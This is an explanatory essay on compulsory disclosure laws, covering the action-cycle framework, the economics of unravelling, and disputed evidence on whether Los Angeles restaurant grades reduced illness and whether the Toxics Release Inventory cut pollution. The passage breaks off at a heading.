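# Targeted transparency mandates: when compulsory disclosure changes behaviour, and what this means for disclosing decisions delegated to AI

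## What is a targeted transparency mandate, and how is it meant to work?

A targeted transparency mandate is a law that requires firms or public bodies to publish specified facts in a standard form, so that other people's reactions to those facts will push those organisations to change their conduct. Such laws require the nutrition panel on packaged food, the quarterly accounts of a listed company and the hygiene grade in a Los Angeles restaurant window. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) observed in *Targeting Transparency* that governments increasingly use these mandates where rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. Some proposals would apply them to decisions that firms and governments delegate to artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

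The term "targeted transparency" comes from *Full Disclosure* (2007), in which Fung, Graham and Weil compare fifteen American schemes and three international ones. The book defines it as a legal requirement to disclose standardised, comparable facts about specific products or practices to a broad audience, for a public purpose beyond openness itself. Each scheme also specifies which firms or public bodies must publish, what it covers, the format and timetable, and how it is enforced. The American law on plant closures has all of these features. To reduce the harm of mass layoffs, it requires large companies to give workers and local leaders sixty days' notice. A company that doesn't owes the affected workers back pay and a fine of up to $500 a day.

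These laws specify precisely who must publish information, but most identify the intended readers only as "the public". Customers, investors, workers, neighbours, journalists and regulators decide for themselves whether to use it. Political bargaining determines who must disclose. When Congress required nutrition labels in 1990, for example, it left out restaurants, where Americans spent about half of their food budgets.

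### What it is not

Freedom-of-information law is the closest thing to a targeted mandate. The American act of 1966 entitles any person to ask a federal agency for records it already holds, and its aim is open government in general. Applicants have to know what to ask for, which favours people who make requests as part of their work. In the chapter *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, Fung and colleagues cite an official count, made fifteen years after the law passed, in which businesses sent 82 per cent of the requests and individuals and public interest groups 1 per cent. A targeted mandate instead requires disclosers to publish information without being asked, and sometimes to collect it for the first time. Confusingly, several American laws on chemical hazards are called "right-to-know" laws, although they are targeted mandates in every respect.

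Warnings also differ from targeted transparency because officials weigh the evidence privately and give the public an instruction. Since 1994, for example, American toy makers have had to print a choking warning on packets of balloons and marbles. A nutrition panel instead lists grams of fat and sugar, and the shopper makes the judgement. Voluntary reporting may contain the same facts as a mandated disclosure, but the firm picks which ones to release and in what form, so buyers can seldom compare firms.

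Workplace safety shows most clearly how disclosure mandates differ from rules of conduct, because American governments have tried several approaches to it. Early factory laws required safeguards such as shields on machinery, and inspectors checked for them. Workers' compensation insurance, which Maryland introduced in 1902, gave employers a financial incentive, since those with more injuries paid higher premiums. In 1983 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration ordered employers to tell workers about the hazardous chemicals around them, and left it to the workers to complain, take precautions or quit. Employers are penalised only for withholding information or giving false information, so an employer who posts an accurate notice has complied in full, however alarming the notice is. Any pressure to use safer chemicals has to come from the people who read it, and neither they nor the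 employer has to do anything in response.

### The action cycle

A mandate relies on a chain of responses that Fung and colleagues call the action cycle. Suppose the law requires a biscuit manufacturer to print the fat and sugar content on the packet. Shoppers notice the figures, understand them, weigh them against price and taste, and buy different biscuits. The manufacturer sees sales fall, works out that the label is the reason, and changes the recipe. The cycle can break at any of these points. Shoppers may not look, or may look and not care. The manufacturer may blame the fall in sales on a rival's advertising.

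It can also run to completion without achieving its purpose, which is why the book separates a policy's effects from its effectiveness. If a shopper responds to a label by switching to biscuits with less sugar and more saturated fat, the policy has had an effect, but it has not been effective, because Congress wanted to reduce heart disease and cancer. Something similar happened in practice. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) reported that many shoppers read the labels to lose weight. They cut their calories but often did not reduce their intake of saturated fat, the more serious risk.

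The users need not be customers. American banks have had to disclose their lending records since 1975. Few people who apply for a mortgage look these up, but community groups do, and they raise the records with regulators when a bank wants to merge. Disclosers also do not always wait for users to react. Weil and colleagues point to research in which American drinking water suppliers that had to report contaminants began to act before the public did.

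Whether the cycle works depends heavily on what the authors call embeddedness, meaning how far the information becomes part of users' routine decisions, and how far users' reactions then become part of disclosers' routine decisions. They judge embeddedness among users by whether the information helps people with something they already want, whether it is available when and where they decide, and whether they can understand it. The chemical data sheets that employers must post do badly on all three counts. Workers in one study understood only about 60 per cent of the contents, job seekers do not see the sheets before they accept a job, and many workers who do understand them can neither leave nor persuade the manager to buy something else.

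Whether disclosure influences an organisation depends on whether users' reactions affect something it cares about and reach it in time. Plant-closure notices fail with both users and disclosers because they come too late. Workers understand the notice and it matters greatly to them, but the company made its decision long before the sixty-day notice period began, and workers and unions can seldom change it. Fung and colleagues rated eight American schemes and found only two, corporate financial reporting and the Los Angeles restaurant grades, highly embedded in the decisions of both users and disclosers. The ratings are their own judgements, made when studies of the schemes' results were already available, so they are better evidence of why some schemes worked than of which new ones will.

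The idea that access to information can change behaviour is older than the policy literature and extends beyond law. The systems analyst Donella Meadows ranked twelve places to intervene in a system by effectiveness, and put the structure of information flows (who has access to what) six places above subsidies, taxes and standards. Her example, quoted on the design site imaginari.es, is a story she had heard about an estate of identical houses. Families with the electricity meter in the front hall reportedly used about 30 per cent less power than those with it in the basement.

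### Why disclosure needs a law

Good performers already have strong reason to advertise their performance, so it is not obvious that disclosure needs to be compulsory. Economists call a strong version of this argument unravelling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economic research, traces it to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981.

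Suppose ten used cars are for sale, worth $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000, and only the sellers know which is which. With no information, buyers offer the average, $5,500. The owners of the five best cars can get more by proving what their cars are worth, so they do. Buyers then know that any car without proof is one of the bottom five, and offer $3,000. The owners of the $4,000 and $5,000 cars now gain by proving their value too, which lowers the average of the rest to $2,000. This continues until only the worst car is left, and buyers can infer its value even if its owner says nothing. On this reasoning, a mandate adds cost and no information.

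The argument depends on several assumptions holding at once. Proof must be free, buyers must know roughly what range of quality is on offer and draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing, and competitors must not be acting strategically toward one another. Dranove and Jin list eight such assumptions and note that many are strong.

The simplest assumption to relax is that proof is free. If proof costs $2,200, the process above stops half-way. The owner of the $5,000 car would keep $2,800 after paying for the certificate, which is less than the $3,000 that buyers offer for an unproven car, so the owners of the five least valuable cars all stay silent.

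The weakest assumption is probably that buyers will treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player could reveal private information to another. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence, and senders' beliefs about them were accurate on average. The mistake appeared when players did not get repeated feedback. People might learn to avoid it with such feedback, but those choosing a surgeon or a pension do not get it either. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may go on believing their own hospital is above average, whatever it fails to publish.

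Competition can discourage even firms with good products from disclosing information. In a model by Hotz and Xiao, products differ in several ways and customers want different things. More information can then make customers more willing to switch, which starts a price war, so a firm with an excellent product may prefer not to disclose even when disclosure is free. Firms may also stay quiet when the information is bad for their whole industry. Cigarette makers did not want to compete over whose product was less deadly, because the comparison would have reminded smokers that all cigarettes were harmful.

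The unravelling argument does not apply to pollution. It depends on buyers who will pay more for better quality, and the people who live downwind of a factory may buy nothing from it.

A firm's silence does not always justify a disclosure mandate. Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that where firms keep quiet only because proof is expensive, compulsory disclosure wastes money, since society pays more for certificates than they are worth. A duty to publish everything a firm knows can also discourage it from learning more. A drug company that must disclose all its findings on side effects, for example, might run fewer studies of them. The case for a mandate is stronger where buyers misread silence or where firms gain from keeping customers uninformed. In those cases, according to much of the theory that Dranove and Jin review, a mandate can leave consumers better off, often at the expense of profits.

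### How mandates spread

The first American mandates came from scandals, a market crash and public campaigns more than from economic theory. In 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* and press exposures of the patent-medicine trade, Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act, which required accurate labels on packaged food shipped between states. The crash of 1929 led to the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which require companies that sell shares to the public to publish regular accounts. In the 1970s trade unions and environmental groups began campaigning for information about toxic chemicals. The workplace rule of 1983 followed, and then a 1986 act that created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals each factory releases.

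Targeted transparency mandates were routine by the end of the twentieth century. *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, by Fung and colleagues, counted 133 final federal rules from 1996 to 2005 that met its definition. Almost a quarter concerned financial disclosure, about as many concerned consumer products, and food and drugs accounted for about 15 per cent each. The environment and the workplace, where the right-to-know campaigns began, together made up only about 12 per cent. The count overstates the number of separate schemes because many of the rules amended existing ones, such as the 2003 rule that added trans fats to nutrition labels. The paper could not estimate how many rules of other kinds agencies issued in the same decade. In 2010 the Affordable Care Act required calorie counts on menus, partly closing the gap that Congress had left for restaurants twenty years earlier.

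Disclosure laws are hard to pass in quiet times because their benefits are small and spread over millions of people, while their costs fall on a few organisations that know how to lobby. A scandal or disaster temporarily changes that balance, and most mandates were passed after one.

### Why a fall after a mandate proves little

That timing makes the results hard to interpret. A law that follows a disaster starts from an unusually bad moment, and the next few years would often look better even without the law. The publicity also frightens firms, and other rules tighten. For example, ratings of how easily cars roll over, shown on new-car stickers, may well have led to more stable vehicles, as a review of *Full Disclosure* in The American Prospect claims. But Congress ordered disclosure of rollover risk in 2000, amid publicity about deaths in Ford Explorers with Firestone tyres, and in 2005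 it also legislated for minimum standards. Comparing cars before and after the stickers therefore cannot separate their effect from that of the publicity and the standards.

Researchers deal with this by looking for a group that the mandate did not reach. Suppose one county orders swimming pools to post their water tests, and infections there fall from 100 a year to 70. In the next county, which has no such rule, they fall from 80 to 65 over the same period. The second county's drop of 15 is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the rule gets credit for the remaining 15 and not for all 30. The method is called difference-in-differences:

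effect = (change where the rule applied) − (change where it did not)

The two counties can start with different infection levels, but the method assumes that without the rule, infections would have changed by the same amount in both. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually check whether infections in the two counties moved together in the years before the rule. That check is weak if the county adopted the rule because of an outbreak. The method also underestimates the rule's effect if pools in the second county clean up because their customers have started to ask questions. When a national law binds every firm from the same day, there is no second county, and researchers have to make do with firms just under a size threshold or states that already had a similar law.

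The effect of a mandate is harder to judge when the mandate itself produces the only figures, because there are no earlier measurements to compare them with. Reported numbers can also fall without a real reduction. Some American manufacturers, for example, reported sudden drops in toxic releases after they changed how they estimated them.

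## Did restaurant hygiene grades make food safer?

Restaurant hygiene grading is the best-known success claimed for targeted transparency, and the claim rests largely on evidence from Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display their inspection results, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. After each inspection a restaurant received a card showing an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or the score itself for anything lower. Each of the 88 cities within the county could decide whether to make display compulsory. Until a city did so, its restaurants received cards but did not have to display them.

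Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after the change. Scores rose by about 5 per cent, restaurants with an A earned about 6 per cent more, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 per cent. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York to South Korea, adopted grades after the study appeared. In 61 per cent of the adoption debates it identified, officials or commentators cited the fall in illness. Fung and colleagues also relied only on research from Los Angeles when they rated restaurant grades as one of the two most embedded American schemes.

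### Inspection scores

The average score in Los Angeles rose from about 75 in 1996 to about 90 at the end of 1998, but most of that rise came from changes in scoring rather than from the cards. In July 1997 the county stopped asking inspectors for an overall impression of each restaurant and began deducting fixed points for each violation. Jin and Leslie estimate that this change added 8 points and that a smaller revision in March 1998 added another 2.3. They attribute 4.4 points to compulsory cards and 3.3 to optional ones.

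Even the 4.4 points are uncertain. Every restaurant received a card at its next inspection, so with no ungraded group, the estimate depends mainly on comparing scores before and after. Scores had also dipped after the television broadcasts, presumably because inspectors became stricter, so part of the later rise may have been a return to normal.

Scores can also rise because inspectors grade more leniently. Before the cards, the distribution of scores was smooth. Afterwards, many restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie think the most likely explanation is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. To check whether kitchens had improved as well, they looked at faults in the building, such as poor ventilation or broken lavatories. Inspectors cannot easily ignore these, because a colleague may notice them on the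 next visit. Such violations fell by the equivalent of 19 per cent, which suggests that some of the improvement was real.

Leniency is a bigger problem where grades have existed for longer. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten American jurisdictions outside Los Angeles. He found that nearly all restaurants in San Diego, which has graded them since 1947, had an A. In a later analysis of nearly 35,000 routine inspections there, NBC 7 San Diego counted 100 Bs, 11 Cs and one score of 68. Diners learn almost nothing from a grade that nearly every restaurant has, and a restaurant with an A can't improve its grade by cleaning further.

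Part of the reason may be that inspectors and restaurateurs get to know each other. Kovács, Lehman and Carroll (2020), in *Grade inflation in restaurant hygiene inspections*, analysed 336,208 inspections by 493 Los Angeles inspectors between 2000 and 2010, and linked inflated grades to repeated dealings between inspectors and restaurateurs.

In New York, which introduced letter grades in July 2010, grades varied widely, but Ho found that a restaurant's score in one year predicted little about how clean it would be later. San Diego's scores were more consistent, even though almost all of its restaurants earned an A. Ho suggests that New York's inspection criteria were too complicated for inspectors to apply uniformly. Reformers had simplified the information given to diners but neglected the inspection process. Inspectors also had to spend time settling the grades of safer restaurants, which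 left them less time for those that posed the greatest health risk.

Restaurants in New York complied better with the hygiene rules after grading began, according to *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015), a draft evaluation from New York University. But the city also waived fines for restaurants that earned an A, and in August 2011 the mayor's office put the savings at more than $3 million over six months. Restaurants therefore had a reason to seek an A even if no customer looked at the grade, so the better compliance is weak evidence that disclosure worked.

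Grading seems to raise scores when a city introduces it. Some of the early 4.4-point gain in Los Angeles probably reflected cleaner kitchens, but an unknown share came from lenient scoring. San Diego's record suggests that grades become less informative once nearly every restaurant has an A.

### Customers' choices

The Los Angeles evidence is stronger on how customers responded than on hygiene scores, because restaurants with grade cards could be compared with restaurants without them. Inspectors visited at random times, so for much of 1998 some restaurants had a card while others were still waiting for one. Jin and Leslie matched inspection records with the quarterly sales-tax payments of 13,544 restaurants, about 57 per cent of those in the county.

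Before restaurants had to display grade cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Once display was compulsory, an A raised revenue by 5.7 per cent, or nearly $15,000 a year for the average restaurant. A B raised it by about 0.7 per cent, and a C lowered it by about 1 per cent. Ho and his co-authors did not re-examine these results or offer evidence against them. Diners responded to hygiene once they could see it, as the action cycle requires.

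Customers reacted much less clearly where display was optional, and restaurants there with a B or C did not do significantly worse than those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had emphasised the compulsory rule without explaining that many cities had not adopted it, so diners who saw no card assumed that the inspector had not come yet. A restaurant could therefore hide a bad grade without losing much business.

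Some restaurants with good hygiene also withheld their grades. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary grades in 2011, and *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that restaurants there agreed to post their grades online after only 58 per cent of subsequent inspections. Many restaurants with the very best results chose not to disclose them, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the published study, although the unravelling argument predicts that the best performers will disclose first. The researchers describe this as countersignalling, in which a restaurant with an excellent reputation sets itself apart from merely good ones by not bothering to prove its quality. Customers who take a missing grade as a bad sign would then avoid some of the cleanest kitchens.

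Evidence from New York is mixed. In survey figures that the campaign group CityHealth uses to promote grading, at least three-quarters of diners said they considered the grade when choosing where to eat. But people can easily overstate this in a survey, and the New York University draft found effects on restaurants' sales that tended towards zero. Rothbart, Schwartz and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion in *What a Difference a Grade Makes*, arguing that this kind of regulation has important effects on the amount and sources of a city's public revenue.

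Kim and Martin (2021) pointed out in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?* that researchers also know little about what diners take a grade to mean. The best-supported finding is still that diners in Los Angeles responded to compulsory cards during the first year, when the cards were new and the broadcasts were recent. Diners may not respond as strongly in a city where grading is decades old.

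### Illness

Jin and Leslie measured illness using hospital admissions across California from 1995 to 1999. In 1998 admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 per cent in the rest of the state. Admissions for other digestive disorders, which restaurant hygiene should not affect, rose by 2.9 per cent in Los Angeles. Their full model combined both comparisons and produced the estimate of about 20 per cent.

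Ho and colleagues initially accepted the figure, but came to doubt it while designing a randomised trial of restaurant grading for Seattle and the surrounding King County. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness were so few and erratic that even a 20 per cent fall would have been hard to detect in their trial. In Los Angeles, hospitals admitted an average of only 213 people a year with salmonella between 1995 and 1999, while laboratories confirmed 1,701 cases. To find out why the effect had appeared so clearly there, the researchers extended the hospital data back to 1983 and collected reports of confirmed illnesses.

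Data from a longer period show that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history peaked in Southern California around 1994. The main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. Health officials warned people about raw eggs, and producers introduced testing and vaccination. Salmonella was already falling when grading began, and it fell just as sharply in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

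| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grading begins in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

*Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people, from Ho and colleagues.*

Between 1997 and 1999 the rate fell by 8.2 in Los Angeles and by 9.3 in Orange County. A difference-in-differences estimate from these two counties would be −8.2 − (−9.3) = +1.1, so Los Angeles did slightly worse than the county without grades. Northern California largely escaped the outbreak, so it had no comparable decline afterwards. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the whole of the rest of the state, which made the end of a regional epidemic look like an effect of grading.

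#### The placebo test

Ho and colleagues checked this explanation with a placebo test, which repeats the analysis in a place where the law did not apply, as if it had. A sound method should find no effect there, so finding one would cast doubt on the original result.

They first reran Jin and Leslie's model for Los Angeles on slightly different data. It estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 27 per cent under compulsory display and 24 per cent under optional display. They then assigned imaginary grading rules to the other counties of Southern California, none of which had changed its policy in those years, and the model still estimated falls of about 24 and 27 per cent. Across 1,000 random versions of these rules, the model produced a statistically significant effect more than 80 per cent of the time, when chance alone should produce one about 5 per cent of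 the time.

#### The missing term and the missing pathogen

The model was also flawed because it allowed foodborne illness and other digestive disorders to follow separate trends in Los Angeles but forced them to share one trend everywhere else. The researchers show the problem using Southern California as the comparison group. Foodborne admissions there fell by 0.19 on the model's logarithmic scale (about 17 per cent), while other digestive admissions rose by 0.09. Los Angeles had almost the same changes, but the model replaced Southern California's two trends with their average, a fall of 0.05. Compared with that average, foodborne illness in Los Angeles seemed to have fallen unusually fast and other disorders to have risen unusually fast. The gap between them produced an apparent effect of −0.28, or about 24 per cent. When the researchers let the two trends differ in the comparison group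 too, the effect was +0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

Jin and Leslie had also left out campylobacter, a bacterium that causes about a quarter of American hospital admissions for bacterial foodborne illness. This was apparently because they counted only diseases that spread through food in at least 90 per cent of cases, and campylobacter does so in about 80 per cent. But their list included types of *E. coli* that also fell below that threshold. Leaving out campylobacter gave salmonella, and therefore the outbreak, more weight in the total.

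Adding the missing term still leaves a statistically significant fall of about 18 per cent under compulsory display when the researchers keep the original diseases and compare Los Angeles with the whole state. The effect disappears when they also include campylobacter, or when they compare Los Angeles with its neighbours instead. The dispute therefore depends on which comparison is right.

#### The reply

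In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that hospital admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They accepted that the fall was clear only against the central and northern parts of the state, and statistically insignificant against the rest of Southern California. They suggested this might be because grading in Los Angeles had also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, in which case comparing Los Angeles with those counties would hide a real effect.

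Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, argued that this was implausible. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants, and inspectors visited each of them once or twice a year, so any effect should have begun there and spread gradually. Instead, the estimated effect was the same size across a region of more than 55,000 square miles within the first three months. Spillovers on that scale would also undermine the original study, which treated nearby counties as unaffected.

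They also added data from 1993 and 1994. Foodborne admissions in Los Angeles and Northern California had clearly not moved together before grading, so Northern California was not a sound comparison group. Jin and Leslie had checked for this only in data from 1995 onward, after the outbreak peaked.

Both sides now agree that the model should have included the missing term, that Los Angeles and its neighbours had similar trends, and that media attention and political pressure make the effect of the cards hard to isolate. They still disagree about why illness fell across the whole region. The outbreak is the much better explanation, because it accounts for why illness fell before 1998 and why other common infections did not drop by a comparable amount.

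Studies elsewhere have not supported the claim. Ho found no discernible reduction in foodborne illness after New York introduced grades, but he had only a short period to study. The best test is a trial in Seattle and King County that introduced grades to different areas in random order. The researchers measured reported illnesses instead of hospital admissions, which gave them an 85 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent fall. Handan-Nader and Ho report no evidence of any health benefit. The trial could easily have missed a reduction of a few per cent, but would probably have detected one as large as that reported in Los Angeles. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, a page that urges city officials to adopt grading, still cites a 13.1 per cent fall in hospital admissions in Los Angeles.

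## Did publishing toxic releases cut pollution?

The Toxics Release Inventory is the American public record of factories' toxic releases. Its supporters claim a larger effect for it than anyone has claimed for restaurant grades. Reported releases fell by 43 per cent between 1988 and 1999, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures, called the inventory a "tremendously successful program". Kraft, Abel and Stephan quote and question that judgement in a paper in EPA's 2004 workshop proceedings, *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions*.

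The inventory began as a response to industrial accidents. In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate and killed an estimated 2,000 people, though some counts are much higher. Soon afterwards a pesticide leak in West Virginia put 150 people in hospital. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment* (Bui and Helgeson, 2007) describes the act's aim as helping communities, health workers and emergency crews prepare for a similar accident. People began to see the inventory as a way to control pollution only after reported releases had fallen.

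A plant must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and handles enough of a listed chemical. The threshold is 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical the plant manufactures or processes, and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in some other way, such as a cleaning solvent. These thresholds apply to the amount the plant handles, not the amount it releases. For each chemical above the threshold, the plant reports how many pounds it released on site and how many it sent elsewhere for disposal or recycling. At first only manufacturers had to report, but in 1998 EPA added other industries, including mines and coal-burning power stations.

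The evidence about the inventory's effect is indirect, because nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before 1987 and researchers cannot tell whether they were already falling. If publication alone had cut releases by two-fifths, the case for disclosure mandates would be strong, since the act puts no limit on what a plant may release.

### How much of the fall was real?

Factories report their own figures, many of them estimates. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui 2005) describes data full of errors, including some plants that reported total releases smaller than the sum of their releases to air, water and land. EPA's quality surveys covered only about 50 plants. The figures for 1987 are so unreliable that researchers often start with 1988.

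The list of chemicals also changes. It began with about 300 entries and had more than 600 by 1995, the year EPA added over 200. Additions raise the national total and removals lower it, so careful studies count only the chemicals that stayed on the list throughout. This method does not detect a plant that replaces a listed chemical with an unlisted one. A total in pounds also does not measure how dangerous the releases are. A plant that switches from a large quantity of a mild chemical to a small quantity of a very toxic one reports a reduction, even if its neighbours are at greater risk.

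A plant that falls just below a reporting threshold also disappears from the data. Suppose two plants use the same cleaning solvent, which a plant must report if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year.

| | Solvent used, year 1 | Released, year 1 | Solvent used, year 2 | Released, year 2 | Reported, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 10,400 | 500 | 9,900 | 480 | nothing |
| Plant B | 40,000 | 1,000 | 38,000 | 900 | 900 |
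| Total | 50,400 | 1,500 | 47,900 | 1,380 | 900 |

*Invented figures, in pounds.*

Actual releases fall 8 per cent, from 1,500 to 1,380 pounds. Reported releases fall 40 per cent, from 1,500 to 900 pounds, mostly because Plant A no longer reports the 480 pounds it still releases into the air. Plant A has broken no rule, and it may even have trimmed its solvent use so that it could stop reporting.

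The federal form does not require plants to report how much of a chemical they use, so the national data cannot show how often this happens. Massachusetts collects this figure and, under a 1989 law, invites plants that stop reporting a chemical to explain why. Lori Snyder used these explanations in a paper in the same EPA proceedings. Between 1990 and 1999 there were 3,758 cases in which a plant reported a chemical one year and not the next, and plants gave a reason in about a third of them. In 66 per cent of those answers, the plant said it was still using the chemical but in amounts below the threshold.

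Snyder then estimated how much of the fall in reported releases was due to plants dropping below the reporting threshold. Reported releases in Massachusetts fell by 54 per cent between 1991 and 1999. If every plant that dropped below the threshold had kept releasing as much as in its last report, the true fall was only 31 per cent, so thresholds would account for about 40 per cent of the apparent improvement. That is a worst case, since it assumes that these plants never cut their releases again, and it relies on a statistical guess about plants that gave no reason for no longer reporting. When she counted only plants that said they had dropped below the threshold, the share fell to about 15 per cent.

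Comparisons between plants were distorted more than the trend. In the worst case, 66 per cent of the plants ranked in the cleanest quarter did not belong there. A neighbour using the inventory to check whether the local factory was cleaner than others could easily have got the wrong answer.

Reporting thresholds probably exaggerated a real fall in toxic releases in Massachusetts. The national figure could be exaggerated more, because federal thresholds are higher for many plants, but the state's mix of industries may not be typical of the country.

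### Did investors and neighbours react?

The first evidence that anyone used the figures came from the stock market. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, and Konar and Cohen (1997) examined the share prices of listed companies on the days when EPA published the inventory. These event studies predict a company's return that day from the movement of the whole market and treat any difference from the actual return as the effect of the news. Both found that companies in the inventory lost value. Khanna and colleagues (1998) reported that chemical companies repeatedly lost value as investors learned to compare one year's figures with the last. According to Bui's summary of this work, companies that had lost value later released less at their own sites. Companies also sent more waste elsewhere, whether their shares had fallen or risen.

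Bui pointed out that the first two studies wrongly treated each company's stock return as independent evidence. Because EPA publishes every company's figures on the same day, other events that day can move many shares together. In 1990 the announcement coincided with an oil price increase by OPEC.

A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose 50 companies each have an unexplained daily return with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. If the returns are independent, the standard error of their average is 2 ÷ √50, or about 0.28 per cent, and an average loss of 0.7 per cent looks like a clear reaction. If each pair of companies has a correlation of 0.2, the calculation becomes

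standard error = 2 × √(1/50 + 49/50 × 0.2) ≈ 0.93 per cent

and the same loss is well within ordinary variation.

Bui reran the analysis for oil companies. On the first announcement day, in June 1989, those in the inventory lost about 0.7 per cent, which the older method counted as significant. She then treated them as a single portfolio to allow for their shares moving together. Over ten years of announcements, the portfolio's return differed significantly from zero on only four of the 50 days she examined, rising twice and falling twice. Oil companies that did not have to report did no better or worse. Her test covers one industry, whose investors may already have known that refineries were dirty, so it does not prove that other shareholders ignored the figures. But it does suggest that the earlier results are much weaker evidence than they seemed.

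The evidence from house prices is similar. Bui and Mayer followed repeated sales of the same homes in Massachusetts and found that reported releases had no significant effect on prices across a zip code. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 0.5 per cent, even where releases had fallen substantially. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland did find an effect closer to the plants, using industries that joined the inventory in 1998 and whose figures became public in 2000. After news coverage of the new data, homes within half a mile of a plant reporting more than 100 tons of releases sold for less, but homes further away did not. An average across a zip code would hide such a local effect.

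Some buyers therefore used the information once the press had pointed out the worst polluters. But the cost fell on home sellers, not the factory, and Bui notes that a polluting plant could conceivably benefit from lower prices nearby. The action cycle stops halfway, because buyers act but the factory has little reason to respond.

### Why did plants clean up?

Studies of individual plants offer better evidence on this than prices do. Bui chose oil refineries because they have few ways to fake an improvement. Crude oil makes up over 90 per cent of what goes into a refinery, so refineries can't easily switch to unlisted chemicals. Between 1988 and 1995 they cut their toxic releases to the air by about 40 per cent, or 42 million pounds. Releases to water rose by more than half, but this added less than 3 million pounds. Refineries also produced more petrol and jet fuel over the period, which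 are associated with higher releases, so the clean-up was real.

Other regulation explains much of the fall in toxic releases. Counties that fail national air-quality standards impose stricter rules on ordinary pollutants such as sulphur dioxide. Refineries in those counties released about 2.6 pounds less toxic material a year for each barrel of daily capacity, where the average across all refineries was 8.7 pounds. Refineries that spent more on running controls for ordinary air pollution also released less toxic material. Bui concludes that part of the fall was a by-product of conventional rules, and that the inventory's admirers had credited it with the results of those rules.

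She also found that disclosure probably did help by prompting state officials to regulate more. Some states used the inventory to set numerical goals for cutting toxic releases. After a state adopted a goal, its refineries released between 10 and 14 pounds less per barrel of daily capacity than other refineries, adjusting for their initial pollution levels. States that offered only advice, education or extra reporting saw no significant difference.

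Bui and Helgeson ran the same analysis on makers of printed circuit boards. The industry's total reported releases fell by 96 per cent between 1988 and 2003, and releases per board fell from 0.03 to 0.004 pounds. Part of the decline came from plants closing or otherwise leaving the data, because those plants had started with about three times the releases of the ones that stayed. But of the 597 plants, the 24 that reported throughout still cut their releases by 83 per cent.

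The Clean Air Act again explains much of the fall in releases. Bui and Helgeson estimate that without its stricter rules in the most polluted counties, releases would have been between 125 and 245 per cent higher. But the Act cannot explain the whole fall, because plants under weaker rules also made large cuts. In 1990 the average circuit-board plant in a county that met the air standards released more than six times as much as one in a county that failed them. By 2003 the first group had caught up, having cut its average by 97 per cent while the second cut its average by 67 per cent. The departure of the dirtiest plants may explain some of this, but we would also expect this pattern if publicity embarrassed the worst performers.

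State goals had an effect in this industry too, even though most states did not penalize plants for missing them. In states with no extra rules, a plant typically released about 2,000 pounds more than the plant ranked just below it in the state. In states with numerical goals, the gap was 325 pounds. Bui and Helgeson suggest that companies did not want to stand out and expected binding rules if they ignored the voluntary ones. If so, disclosure worked partly by making the threat of regulation credible, and would do less where there is no such threat.

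Companies' own explanations are consistent with this. In a survey from the early 1990s that Kraft and his co-authors cite, the two reasons plants gave most often for cutting releases were complying with regulations and protecting their employees' health. In another survey, over half of corporate leaders said pressure from community activists had affected their company.

The plant studies offer little evidence that shareholder pressure drove improvements. Circuit-board plants with listed parent companies were dirtier than privately owned ones and did not improve any faster. In The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory*, Michael Toffel and Glen Dowell report a similar result from a study with Anil Doshi that followed plants after EPA enlarged the list of chemicals. Private companies' plants improved more than those of listed companies, and plants close to their headquarters or to sister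 plants improved more than isolated ones. Large plants did worse than small ones only where they had few neighbours, perhaps because a dominant local employer can resist pressure. These comparisons show which plants improved most, but do not show how much pollution would have fallen without the inventory.

#### Raw data and processed data

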